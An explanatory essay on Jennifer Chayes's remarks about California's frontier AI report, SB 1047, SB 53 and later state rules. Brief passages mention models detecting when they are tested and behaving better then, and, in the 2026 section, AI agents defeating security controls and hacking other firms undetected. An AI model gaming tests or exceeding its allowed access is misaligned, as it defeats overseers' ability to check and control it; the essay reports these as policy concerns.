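# Jennifer Chayes's public remarks on the California frontier AI report

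## Who Chayes is and what the California report says

Jennifer Tour Chayes is the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked her and two other experts to advise California on governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which has 23 authors. Chayes's public remarks on the subject are few and mostly short. Understanding them requires some background on her career, the bill Newsom vetoed the day he appointed her, and the report's recommendations.

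Chayes trained as a mathematical physicist. She took her doctorate at Princeton in 1983, became a professor of mathematics at UCLA in 1987, and became known for her work on phase transitions, the abrupt changes in a large system when some quantity crosses a critical value, as when water freezes. Chayes and her co-authors studied a similar change in computer science: as more constraints are added to a random set of logical constraints, it goes suddenly from almost surely solvable to almost surely unsolvable. She also works on the mathematics of growing networks. In 1997 she joined Microsoft to co-found its Theory Group, and she later founded three laboratories there, in New England, New York City and Montreal, according to CITRIS's *Jennifer Chayes*, a University of California profile. Berkeley named her dean of its computing and data science division in 2019, according to the University of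 California Office of the President's *Establishment of a College of Computing, Data Science, and Society* (2023), and she arrived in January 2020, according to WIA Report's *Berkeley's Jennifer Tour Chayes Honored by the Association for Computing Machinery* (2021). The university's regents voted in May 2023 to make the division a college, BigDATAwire (2023) reported. She still leads it, and signed the dean's letter in the UC Berkeley College of Computing, Data Science, and Society's *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

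### SB 1047, the veto and the assignment

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the vetoed bill, SB 1047, which both houses passed at the end of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, and to costly modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model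 acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

An independent auditor would have checked each developer every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, and they could not have retaliated against employees who reported dangers to the state. For a violation that caused injury or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the yearly updates to the computing thresholds.

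In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, so strict standards would apply to even the basic functions of a large system. These objections conflict somewhat, since the first suggests covering more models and the second suggests exempting many uses of the large ones. Newsom still accepted the bill's aim. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if it were based on empirical evidence and science.

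The same day, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named the people who would help supply that basis. Newsom had asked Chayes, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to help California develop workable guardrails for generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content). They were to focus on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, their capabilities and their risks. The announcement did not define that phrase, but read plainly, it means a study of where the models' capabilities are heading and what dangers come with them.

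In the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), published on December 11, 2024, the three promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025, a round of comment, and a final report by summer. The draft came out on March 18, 2025, and the Office of the Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) invited academics, experts and other stakeholders to comment. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions. The final version, released on June 17, 2025, added material on the risks of frontier models, a sharper critique of computing thresholds, and an acknowledgment that compulsory disclosure can raise First Amendment problems.

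The California report is more a set of principles for lawmakers than an analysis of AI's trajectory. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of the state of the technology mostly on an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Contributors to that report disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and Bommasani and colleagues made no forecast of their own. They also took no position on any particular bill, and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental cost of data centers.

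### What the working group recommended

The report's recommendations follow the principle "trust but verify." Developers know the most about their own models, so the state should use that expertise and let them build. They also have a financial interest in those models, so the state should require them to disclose what they know and make it possible for outsiders to check. Bommasani and colleagues support the need for verification with historical examples. Tobacco companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt about whether smoking was harmful, while their own research confirmed that it was. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled the course of global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

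The working group was careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. Some commenters still objected to the comparison because AI companies already publish safety reports and frameworks voluntarily. That is a fair point about their conduct so far, but the argument depends only on a seller having most of the evidence and a reason to slant it, and voluntary publication does not remove that reason.

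Disclosure is the most developed of the proposals. The working group picked out five matters on which developers should tell the public more:

- how they acquire training data
- how they assess and reduce risks
- how they protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft
- how they and others test a model before release
- how people use it afterward

Developers disclose too little for lawmakers to tell whether existing precautions are enough. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on openness, gave them an average of 32 percent on the sources of their data, 31 percent on risk mitigation and 15 percent on the effects of their models in use. The working group generally preferred publication to confidential filing, reasoning that journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a harm.

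The report acknowledges that disclosure can expose trade secrets or security holes, and that reporting takes time. But it argues that the industry has not reached the "Pareto frontier", the point beyond which more of one good thing means less of another. Companies already hold much of the information for internal purposes, and their competitors know some of it, so publishing it would add little risk or work. This is plausible for general descriptions of safety practice, but the report states it as a strong belief and does not measure the risk or work involved. Some commenters on the draft had asked for more attention to these drawbacks.

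The working group also wanted third-party evaluation, meaning tests by people whom the developer neither employs nor pays, because a developer can disclose only what it has found out. Outside evaluators are numerous and varied, and they have no commercial tie to the result. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so many evaluators now risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if they probe a model for flaws. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for good-faith testing like the one that security researchers have. The working group endorsed the idea and also called for a channel to pass findings on to every affected company, because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Commenters pointed out that outside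 evaluation is a young field with no agreed standards, so protecting the right to test does not yet ensure that the results are reliable.

Some facts will reach the public only if an employee reveals them. Many existing whistleblower protections apply only to reports of lawbreaking. A company could release a model in breach of its own published safety policy without breaking any law, and an employee who reported it might have no protection. The working group therefore suggested that lawmakers consider covering a broader range of good-faith reports about risk, with clear and secure channels for making them. It left open whether to include contractors, noting that wider coverage brings more accountability and more expense. SB 1047 had gone further, counting contractors and some unpaid advisers as employees.

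The fourth proposal is adverse event reporting, which means collecting reports of harm in one place after a model is released so that patterns show up early, as is already done for aviation and vaccines. Even good testing misses problems, and a regulator cannot list in advance every way a general-purpose model might go wrong. Bommasani and colleagues proposed that the law require developers to report, while users could do so voluntarily. Reporting would begin with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports do not bury the serious ones, and the list would widen with experience. The reports would go to the agencies that already oversee the field in question, which may be able to act without a new AI law. Bommasani and colleagues concede that harms are underreported even where the law requires reports, and that someone has to pay for reading them. One federal scheme for cyber incidents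 will cost an estimated several billion dollars over ten years. Several commenters complained that the draft never defined an adverse event precisely, and the final report still leaves the definition to whoever designs the system.

Lawmakers must also decide which developers all of these duties should bind, the question over which Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Laws usually set a threshold, a number above which the rules apply. The working group compared four kinds and told lawmakers to choose according to the purpose of the rule. It advised against thresholds based on company size, because firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI have small staffs by ordinary business measures, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer can build a highly influential model. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easier to defend, since developers can estimate that figure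 before they start, but it predicts risk poorly. Better algorithms keep lowering the computation that a given ability requires, and newer models gain much of their ability from computation at the time of use. The working group concluded that computing power should not be the only threshold and may work best as a simple first filter. Measured dangerous capabilities and the number of people who depend on a model track the actual concerns more closely, but evaluators do not yet agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, and developers of freely downloadable models often cannot know how many people depend on them.

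The choice is harder because nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before it is released. Duties that begin before training, as several in SB 1047 did, therefore have to rest on something like computing power or cost, despite the faults of those measures. The working group pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which starts from a computing threshold but lets regulators weigh other criteria, and urged that any law include a way to change both the threshold and what it measures.

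The vetoed bill, SB 1047, already contained some form of the report's proposals for published safety practices, outside scrutiny, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The report's eight principles contain no equivalent of the bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk or its requirement for a shutdown capability.

### Whose words they are

None of these sentences can be quoted as Chayes's own words. She, Cuéllar and Li were the co-leads. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers, with five senior advisers and a writing and editing group of thirteen. Fourteen of the 23 authors came from Stanford and five from Berkeley. The suggested citation lists Bommasani and Singer first and the co-leads last, and no chapter is credited to the person who drafted it. Some parts do reflect particular authors' earlier work. For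 example, the chapter on adverse events builds on a recommendation by a national AI advisory committee, which some of the report's authors also wrote, according to a footnote that doesn't name them.

As a co-lead, Chayes shares responsibility for what the group published, and she presumably accepted its main recommendations. The text doesn't show which phrases she chose, which points she would have put more strongly, or where she gave way to a colleague, so "trust but verify" can be attributed only to the group. The authors stated that they wrote as independent scholars and did not represent their institutions, so the recommendations are not Berkeley's. By contrast, the September 29, 2024 announcement from the Office of the Governor of California gives three sentences under Chayes's name alone.

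## What she said in 2024 about taking the role and about innovation and safety

Chayes's college was already working with the state a year before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In September 2023 he signed an executive order that gave state agencies 60 days to report on the uses and risks of GenAI, and until January 2024 to issue guidelines for the public sector. Two of the agencies entered a formal partnership with the college and Li's institute at Stanford, according to The Daily Californian, Berkeley's student newspaper. Tiffany Lohwater, the college's assistant dean of communications, said the partnership would study the broader effects of GenAI and consider how California could advance its leadership in the field. The partners also planned a joint summit.

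The summit took place in San Francisco on May 29, 2024. Chayes spoke there, and her college helped organize it. In a written statement in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom convenes GenAI leaders for landmark summit* (2024), she said there was a "window of opportunity" to pursue "a measured approach that incentivizes innovation while ensuring safety". She didn't say what such an approach would include, or which aim should take priority if a precaution delayed a useful product. "Measured approach" was also the administration's phrase, and the governor's office used it again that September to describe the 2023 order.

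She was more specific on stage, in a conversation with Newsom and Li that lasted about an hour. Two news reports, GovTech's *AI Summit* and Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*, quote a few of her sentences and paraphrase the rest.

### Safety through wide use

Chayes said that GenAI could be a "great democratizer" if everyone had the means to use it on their own problems and those of their communities. She saw limited access as a major obstacle, which GovTech likened to internet deserts, places without adequate service. She also said that people would find out where GenAI was "going off track" by using it, because there must always be a human in the loop. That phrase usually means that a person checks a system's output before anything depends on it, and in Chayes's account those people also discover the system's faults. Courthouse News reported her reasoning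 that AI gets more testing, and so becomes safer, if many communities use it and not just a few large companies.

This is a good argument about common faults. A developer's testers can't anticipate every use, and a rural clinic will ask a model questions the testers never thought of. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer about public benefits once in every thousand uses. A tester who tries it a thousand times has only about a 63 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. A million uses by the public will produce it about a thousand times, and somebody will probably notice.

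The argument is much weaker for rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million uses has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in that same million. If it does severe damage, the public discovers it by being harmed. Human checking is also limited to errors people can recognize. A caseworker who knows a family will spot a wrong income figure but may miss a wrong dosage. When someone deliberately misuses a model, the human in the loop is the person who wants the harm. Wider access brings in more testers, but also more malicious users, who have no reason to report what they find.

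Chayes seems to have left room for such exceptions. She said the solution to "a lot of the risks" was "putting it out there", building as communities and "testing the heck out of it" along the way. She didn't say this would solve all of them, and her remarks don't rule out testing before release as well. The working group she later co-led warned in its March 2025 draft that without proper safeguards powerful AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms", CalMatters (2025) reported. Those are the group's words and can't be credited to her, but they describe harm that learning from use cannot undo.

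When Newsom asked whether 2024 might bring the last free and fair election, Chayes replied that she believed it was possible, according to Courthouse News. Li agreed that the threat to democracy was real and said that public education was essential to countering it. Chayes's answer is hard to reconcile with her general remedy, because people who use GenAI to deceive voters are getting what they want from it, so there is no malfunction for a community to find. Wide use might still help indirectly if people who have made a fake video themselves are quicker to suspect one, but neither news report attributes that argument to Chayes.

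### Open models and education

Chayes also argued for open models, though the two reports differ on how far she went. According to GovTech, she proposed that the state separate the models it uses from those developed in the private sector and make its own models open, which could produce fairer outcomes for the people it serves. In that account, transparent systems combined with the government's large stores of data could also improve health care and social services. Courthouse News reported the broader view that AI in general should be open source and not proprietary. Both outlets paraphrased her, so it isn't clear which she meant.

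The case for openness is clearest in public services. If an agency publishes a model that helps decide who receives food aid, outside researchers can run the same case through it under different names or addresses and see whether the answer changes. A company with a private model can refuse them access. Publishing the source code would not be enough, because the researchers would need the model's weights or at least free use of the model. The government's data is a harder problem, because health and welfare records are among the most private a state holds, and a model trained on them can sometimes reproduce them.

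Openness also removes a safeguard, because a company can alter a model it runs on its own servers or cut off a user, but nobody can take back weights that the public has downloaded. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that rules about how people may use a model can't restrain hackers, terrorists or rival nations who have a copy, so the developer has to take precautions before releasing it.

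Mowshowitz was attacking Newsom's apparent preference for regulating uses, and his argument is about models capable of catastrophe. A small model that answers questions about school meals can't cause one. If Chayes meant only government systems like that, his objection mostly doesn't apply to her remarks, unless the state built those systems on a frontier model. But it is a serious objection to the general claim in Courthouse News.

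Chayes called for education at scale as a way for California to keep its lead, GovTech reported. She said applications for Berkeley's degrees in computer science, data science and statistics had risen by nearly 50 percent for the coming year. Her proposals for community testing and human oversight depend on education more than the article suggests, because both need people outside the AI companies who can judge a system. But most students who applied in 2024 would not graduate until about 2028, and a rise in applications doesn't create more places.

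She and Li also wanted a "moonshot mentality", a combined effort by universities, government, nonprofits and industry. Li pointed to the internet and GPS as innovations that came out of the public sector. Public money for research and teaching would benefit a college like the one Chayes runs, which is a reason to examine the arguments for it closely but not to reject them.

Li dismissed scenarios of human extinction as science fiction that day and worried that a bill regulating models by size would hurt small developers and protect large ones. Neither news report includes a comment from Chayes on extinction or on that bill, though it is easy to credit Li's views to both of them. GovTech wrote that Chayes "agreed with Li", but the point that followed was about access.

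### The statement of September 29, 2024

Four months later, on the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California published three sentences from Chayes about her new role. She began by saying that she was honored "to continue the partnership between UC Berkeley, Stanford and Governor Newsom", and that it would draw on the world's greatest scientists and thinkers on AI, many of them in California. She was presenting the assignment as an extension of the 2023 arrangement, which had involved the same institutions except for Cuéllar's Carnegie Endowment. But the 2023 order dealt largely with the government's own use of GenAI, and the three experts now had to advise on guardrails for the most powerful models that companies build.

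Her second sentence contains nearly everything she said that day about innovation and safety. She said it was critical to "nurture a robust innovation economy and foster academic research", and that "this is how we'll ensure AI benefits the most people, in the most ways". She thus presented innovation and research as the means to widely shared benefits. It makes some sense to name both, because competing companies tend to make a technology cheaper and more varied, while universities can study questions that no company would profit from answering, including some about safety. But a thriving industry builds what sells, and that may not reach the most people. At the summit, Chayes had treated broad benefit as depending on a deliberate effort to give everyone access.

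The sentence ends with the words "while protecting from bad actors and grave harms". Chayes may have meant that innovation and research would themselves provide the protection, for instance through better methods of testing models. Or she may have meant that protection should go on alongside them, by some means she didn't name. The second reading seems more natural, but both are possible. Either way, this part of the statement goes beyond what she had said about risk in May. Deliberate misuse and severe harms are the two problems that wide public testing handles worst. She did not define "bad actors" or "grave harms".

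In the last sentence she offered her college's "cutting edge science" and policy recommendations to help meet these goals. She did not propose any regulatory measure, such as a disclosure rule, outside audit, legal liability or a limit on releasing a model. This is weak evidence of her views on regulation, because she was speaking at the start of a study meant to work out what the guardrails should be, in an announcement written by the governor's office, and neither of her colleagues proposed any such measure either.

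The three statements differ more in how they relate innovation to safety. Cuéllar weighed the two against each other, saying that frontier AI's potential for enormous benefits and its real risks called for "sustained, careful judgment" and that he hoped to help California get the balance right. Li treated safety as a condition of innovation, calling safe and responsible AI essential to the state's "innovation ecosystem". She also said that effective governance had to depend on scientific evidence about how best to foster innovation and reduce risk. Only Li said this, although it fits the later work of all three so well that a reader could easily attribute it to Chayes. Chayes said only that science needed support and that her college could provide it, not that lawmakers should wait for science or be bound by it.

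Her statement suggests that she agreed to serve because she was honored to be asked, her college already worked with the governor, and she thought Berkeley's scientists could help. People commonly give such reasons of institutional service in announcements like this, and she may have had others she didn't share. She offered her college's help, but the work wasn't Berkeley's alone. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models explained in December 2024 that scholars at the co-leads' institutions would give input.

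A limited search found no fuller account by Chayes of why she accepted the role, and no public position of hers on SB 1047. Her acceptance doesn't reveal one, since a supporter of the bill would have had as much reason as an opponent to want a say in what replaced it. That December, Bloomberg Law's *Newsom's California AI Safety Experts Eye Less Intrusive Policy* (2024) cited people involved in the project as saying that the group might recommend something less intrusive for developers than the vetoed bill. The article doesn't reveal Chayes's position on the bill either, and its opening doesn't identify the people it cites.

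### Criticism of the panel

Supporters of SB 1047 immediately objected to the people Newsom had chosen, chiefly Li. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that she had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, which had backed the bill, found it "ironic" to give the job of designing guardrails to people who had been "very outspoken against it", and she doubted that anything meaningful would result. Her remarks appeared in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a news article reposted on the blog meetrajeshwar (2024). Mowshowitz accused Newsom of regulatory capture, meaning that the industry was steering the official who was supposed to regulate it. He cited Li's role and Newsom's interest in regulating uses, which is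 thin evidence for such a strong charge.

Li replied in the same article that it would be ironic to design safeguards without the experts who build AI, including those in universities and startups. She said that if their presence was a conflict of interest, so was the presence of Big Tech's leaders, who had long had "the biggest seat at the table". Her first point is a good reason to consult such experts, but Olle's complaint was about who would be in charge. Conflicts of interest at larger companies also don't remove anyone else's.

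It is doubtful how far any of this applies to Chayes. Olle spoke of "people" in the plural, but the article didn't name Chayes, and the evidence for the complaint concerned Li's startup and Li's opposition to the bill. Chayes had spent two decades at Microsoft, and a critic could fairly have asked about that, though a past job is a weaker tie to the industry than a current company. Her remarks at the summit don't put her clearly for or against the industry. Her preference for open models over proprietary ones would not suit a company that sells access to a closed model, as OpenAI does, but Meta, which released the weights of its leading models, also fought SB 1047.

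## What she said in 2025 and 2026 about evidence, the report and the law that followed

Chayes spoke more personally about the assignment in an interview on ACM ByteCast (2025), a podcast from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. The transcript dates from January 2025, two months before the working group published its draft. She said she was "very happy" that Newsom had asked her, Li and Cuéllar to help California develop safe and responsible AI while encouraging uses that would "bridge the digital divide", the gap between people with good access to computing and people without it. Her September 2024 statement hadn't mentioned that gap, and none of the report's eight principles deals with it.

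Her remarks in the interview also bear on a question left open at the 2024 summit, whether she wanted openness for all AI or only for the government's own systems. She said she didn't want models "locked down and closed to protect us", because people might then be unable to use them to solve their own problems. She was speaking of models in general, which suggests she meant all AI. But "locked down" could refer to secret weights or to restrictions on who may use a model, and a company can keep its weights secret while letting anyone use the model through a website. In the same answer she said people had to be "deeply cognizant of the potential harm."

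To address that harm, Chayes and Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, were designing a four-week course module on how to question and use generative AI. Chayes hoped to offer it through California's community colleges, which have two million students.

She told one story about a company acting on evidence, though she didn't connect it with her work for the state. Timnit Gebru, then a postdoctoral researcher in one of her Microsoft labs, wrote a paper with Joy Buolamwini showing that image recognition systems failed on Black faces. Chayes said that she and her colleagues took the result to the company's top executives, and that Microsoft walked away from a large contract with a police department. The evidence worked in that case because executives chose to listen, while the California report is more concerned with companies that don't.

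The governor's office quoted none of the three co-leads when it released the draft in March 2025 or the final version in June. On July 15, the co-leads discussed the report at the headquarters of the Bay Area Council, a business group, with a former Newsom adviser as moderator. The Bay Area Council's *Council Hosts Release of Landmark AI Report* praises the report for avoiding "prescriptive or restrictive recommendations" but doesn't quote the co-leads. The council lobbies for flexible AI rules, so its summary is a poor guide to what Chayes said. The main sources for her position on evidence in 2025 are two texts that carry her name along with many others.

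### How the report treats evidence

Newsom had written in his veto message that a California law must rest on empirical evidence and science. Bommasani and colleagues counted as evidence not only harm that has already happened, but also historical comparisons, computer simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If only past harm counted, the state could not legislate against a catastrophe until after the first one. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. They also thought the science of testing AI was too immature for a standard comparable to the randomized trials often required in medicine.

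A broad definition lets in weaker evidence, and historical comparisons depend especially on which cases are chosen. The working group chose moments at which regulation could have changed the outcome. One was the early internet, whose designers assumed a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses years before, but by then the design was hard to change. The report's shorter examples are pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. Rules helped or probably would have helped in all of these cases, so they don't show how often early rules turn out to be useless.

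The working group took its central difficulty, the "evidence dilemma", from the international report led by Bengio. A government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work or aren't needed, while one that waits may be unprepared. The dilemma is much harder to resolve for some risks than for others. Evidence is already clear for scams, sexual images made without consent, biased or false output and violations of privacy. It is growing but incomplete for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large job losses and loss of human control. Experts who looked at the same incomplete evidence disagreed about whether society-wide harm was months or decades away.

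Some of that evidence changed while the group was writing. The final version cites OpenAI's April 2025 warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also cites signs that models can often detect when they are being tested. This is a problem for any policy that relies on tests, because a model may behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

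### The article in *Science*

On July 31, 2025, Chayes and 19 other scholars published "Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" in the journal *Science*. Eight of the 20, including all three co-leads, had also worked on the California report. Bommasani, who was lead author on both, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that the article reflected the group's consensus, so Chayes shares its position, but no sentence in it can be credited to her personally.

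The 20 people who reached this consensus could still differ. One co-author, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, later objected to regulating AI based on its capabilities. In *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) compared this to jailing people for crimes they might commit.

The article begins with the problem of what counts as credible evidence. Health officials rely on trials and observed results, while economic officials also accept forecasts. Medicine has formal systems for grading the quality of findings, but AI policy has no system as settled. Chayes and her co-authors pointed to Bengio's report instead of proposing their own standard. Its writers judged sources by their originality, influence and openness about methods and limitations.

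Evidence also has to be actionable, meaning that it should help a government decide what to do. For this, the article mainly uses marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Suppose that 100 people without laboratory training try to plan one step in making a dangerous virus. With only a search engine, 10 of them produce a workable plan, and with an AI model as well, 14 do. The model's marginal risk on that step is 4 in 100, not 14 in 100. Restricting the model could prevent at most the four extra successes, while checks by the companies that sell biological materials could stop any of the 14. The article recommends strengthening defenses of this kind because they also reduce the risk that exists without AI.

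The measured marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. If the next model raises the number to 18 and evaluators compare it only with the previous model, its marginal risk is again 4 in 100. A long series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single comparison showing it. A fixed baseline, such as a search engine, avoids this problem. The California report refers more loosely to risks that "society is accustomed to from prior technologies", which could come to include the risks of last year's AI.

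Most of the article is about how policy can produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. Its proposals overlap with the report's but are more specific about testing before release. It proposes that testers disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish bad news. These details matter because a finding of no danger means much less after two days of testing than after two months, and news reports suggested that some companies were cutting testing time. The article recommends that governments require major companies to disclose their safety practices but only incentivize testing, which is a weak point because disclosure depends on testing.

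Each source of evidence can correct the others. In the virus example, a developer's test before release might give the figure of 4 in 100. If the developer publishes its method, an outside laboratory can repeat the test with more skillful questions and perhaps find 9. The laboratory may have to get around the model's safeguards to do this, so Chayes and her co-authors also called for a safe harbor for researchers. Monitoring after release can show whether people are attempting such misuse.

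The article doesn't settle how much evidence should lead to action. It mentions "if-then" protocols, in which a government decides beforehand what it will do if a certain finding appears. For example, a law might require a developer to add safeguards once a model's marginal risk on a standard test passes 10 in 100. People who disagree about whether that will ever happen could still agree on the rule. But Chayes and her co-authors left the link between evidence and action to future work, and a legislature could adopt all their evidence-gathering proposals without committing to act on the results.

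### The objections about delay and liability

Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chaired the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, thought the March 2025 draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. He told CalMatters that it gave lawmakers little direction and could slow down bills against known harms. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, also wanted more specific proposals, though he considered the draft progress. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and a technology trade association both praised the draft. Since both praised it, the draft had probably left the most contested choices open.

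The *Science* article warns that calls for evidence have sometimes served to justify inaction, and it says policymakers should not remain idle while the evidence is incomplete. That answers the charge that the group wanted no legislation, because compulsory disclosure needs a law. It doesn't answer Mehta Stein's complaint about known harms. The report itself describes the evidence on scams and sexual deepfakes as clear, so the evidence dilemma gives no reason to wait on them. The working group could fairly say that Newsom had asked about frontier models and not about every misuse of AI, but a legislator might still take the study as a reason to postpone legislating on any of it.

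After the final report appeared, Mehta Stein repeated the criticism with David Evan Harris, a Berkeley scholar who had reviewed the draft. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025) likened Newsom's decision to commission a study to the "deny and delay playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The comparison is unfair to the working group, which publicly warned of severe harms and said that the time for setting good rules might run out, while the tobacco companies had played down the danger. Mehta Stein and Harris accepted that Newsom might not have intended the delay. Their argument about its effects is stronger, because the report came out more than halfway through the legislative year, too late to shape a new liability bill.

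They also objected that the report did not substantively discuss liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. They wanted people injured by AI products to be able to hold the companies responsible. The report discusses lawsuits chiefly as a consequence of secrecy. Its main example is the 1998 tobacco settlement, which required companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that developers with sound, openly documented practices would face fewer suits. None of the report's eight principles deals with who should pay when a model causes harm.

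The *Science* article doesn't fill this gap, since it mentions liability only to shield researchers from it. Disclosure would help an injured person show what a company knew, but it doesn't settle whether the company owes anything or whether the victim must prove carelessness. Liability also has limits, because it applies after the damage is done and no company can fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Those limits are a reason to have safety rules as well, but they don't justify omitting liability. Neither the CalMatters article nor the one by Mehta Stein and Harris includes a reply from Chayes, and a limited search found none elsewhere.

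### SB 53 and the joint statement

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) includes a joint statement by Chayes, Li and Cuéllar, who said that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report. This was more reserved than Newsom's comment in the same release that the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. "Towards" implies that something remained to be done, but the co-leads didn't say what.

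The law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they apply national and international standards and industry best practices. They must also assess catastrophic risks and publish transparency reports, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning companies' voluntary commitments into requirements for all of them. The published summaries don't list the sources of training data or how people use a model after release, two subjects on which the working group had wanted more openness.

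SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and creates a system for reporting serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from a company that doesn't comply. These penalties don't compensate people harmed by a model, so the law didn't resolve the objection about liability. The state's technology department must recommend updates every year, which fits the working group's advice that rules should be able to change with the technology.

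As "towards" implies, SB 53 leaves work undone, mostly on verification. A year later, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called on officials to study whether independent organizations should have to verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file, which would have been unnecessary if SB 53 already required it. The official summaries also don't mention the safe harbor for outside researchers that the working group had endorsed. Under SB 53, an employee might expose a false claim and the attorney general might punish it, but no outsider had to examine companies' claims routinely.

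The joint statement ends with a call for AI policy to continue emphasizing "thoughtful scientific review" and "keeping America at the forefront of technology." It doesn't rank the two, though a careful review can delay a product while a foreign competitor releases one. The report had argued that the two aims support each other because safety failures would damage the reputation of American AI abroad. That argument is persuasive for products whose buyers can recognize poor quality, but less so when a company can gain a lead by skipping a test its customers will never hear about.

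American leadership was also an argument in the dispute over whether states should regulate AI. Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* noted that Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules when the report came out. The joint statement takes no position on federal limits. In the report, the working group saw a role for states in trying out new policies, but urged them to align their rules so that developers don't face a patchwork of requirements. It also observed that weak federal tobacco rules had once overridden stronger state efforts. A reader could take that as a warning against a moratorium, but the group didn't present it as one.

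SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, but the law didn't call for building it. Mehta Stein and Harris expected the University of California to house the cluster. It would suit Chayes's long-standing interest in wider access and might benefit her university, but the joint statement doesn't mention it.

### The changes of 2026

California returned to verification in September 2026, after companies disclosed that AI agents had defeated security controls and hacked other firms, sometimes undetected for months. Newsom signed legislation on certifying independent organizations to review AI models for safety. His executive order of September 18 then asked for advice on placing such organizations inside the companies' labs and on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*,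 noted that Newsom was reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The resulting recommendations went well beyond SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing at every stage from training to use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to build on the proposals. He said in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest.

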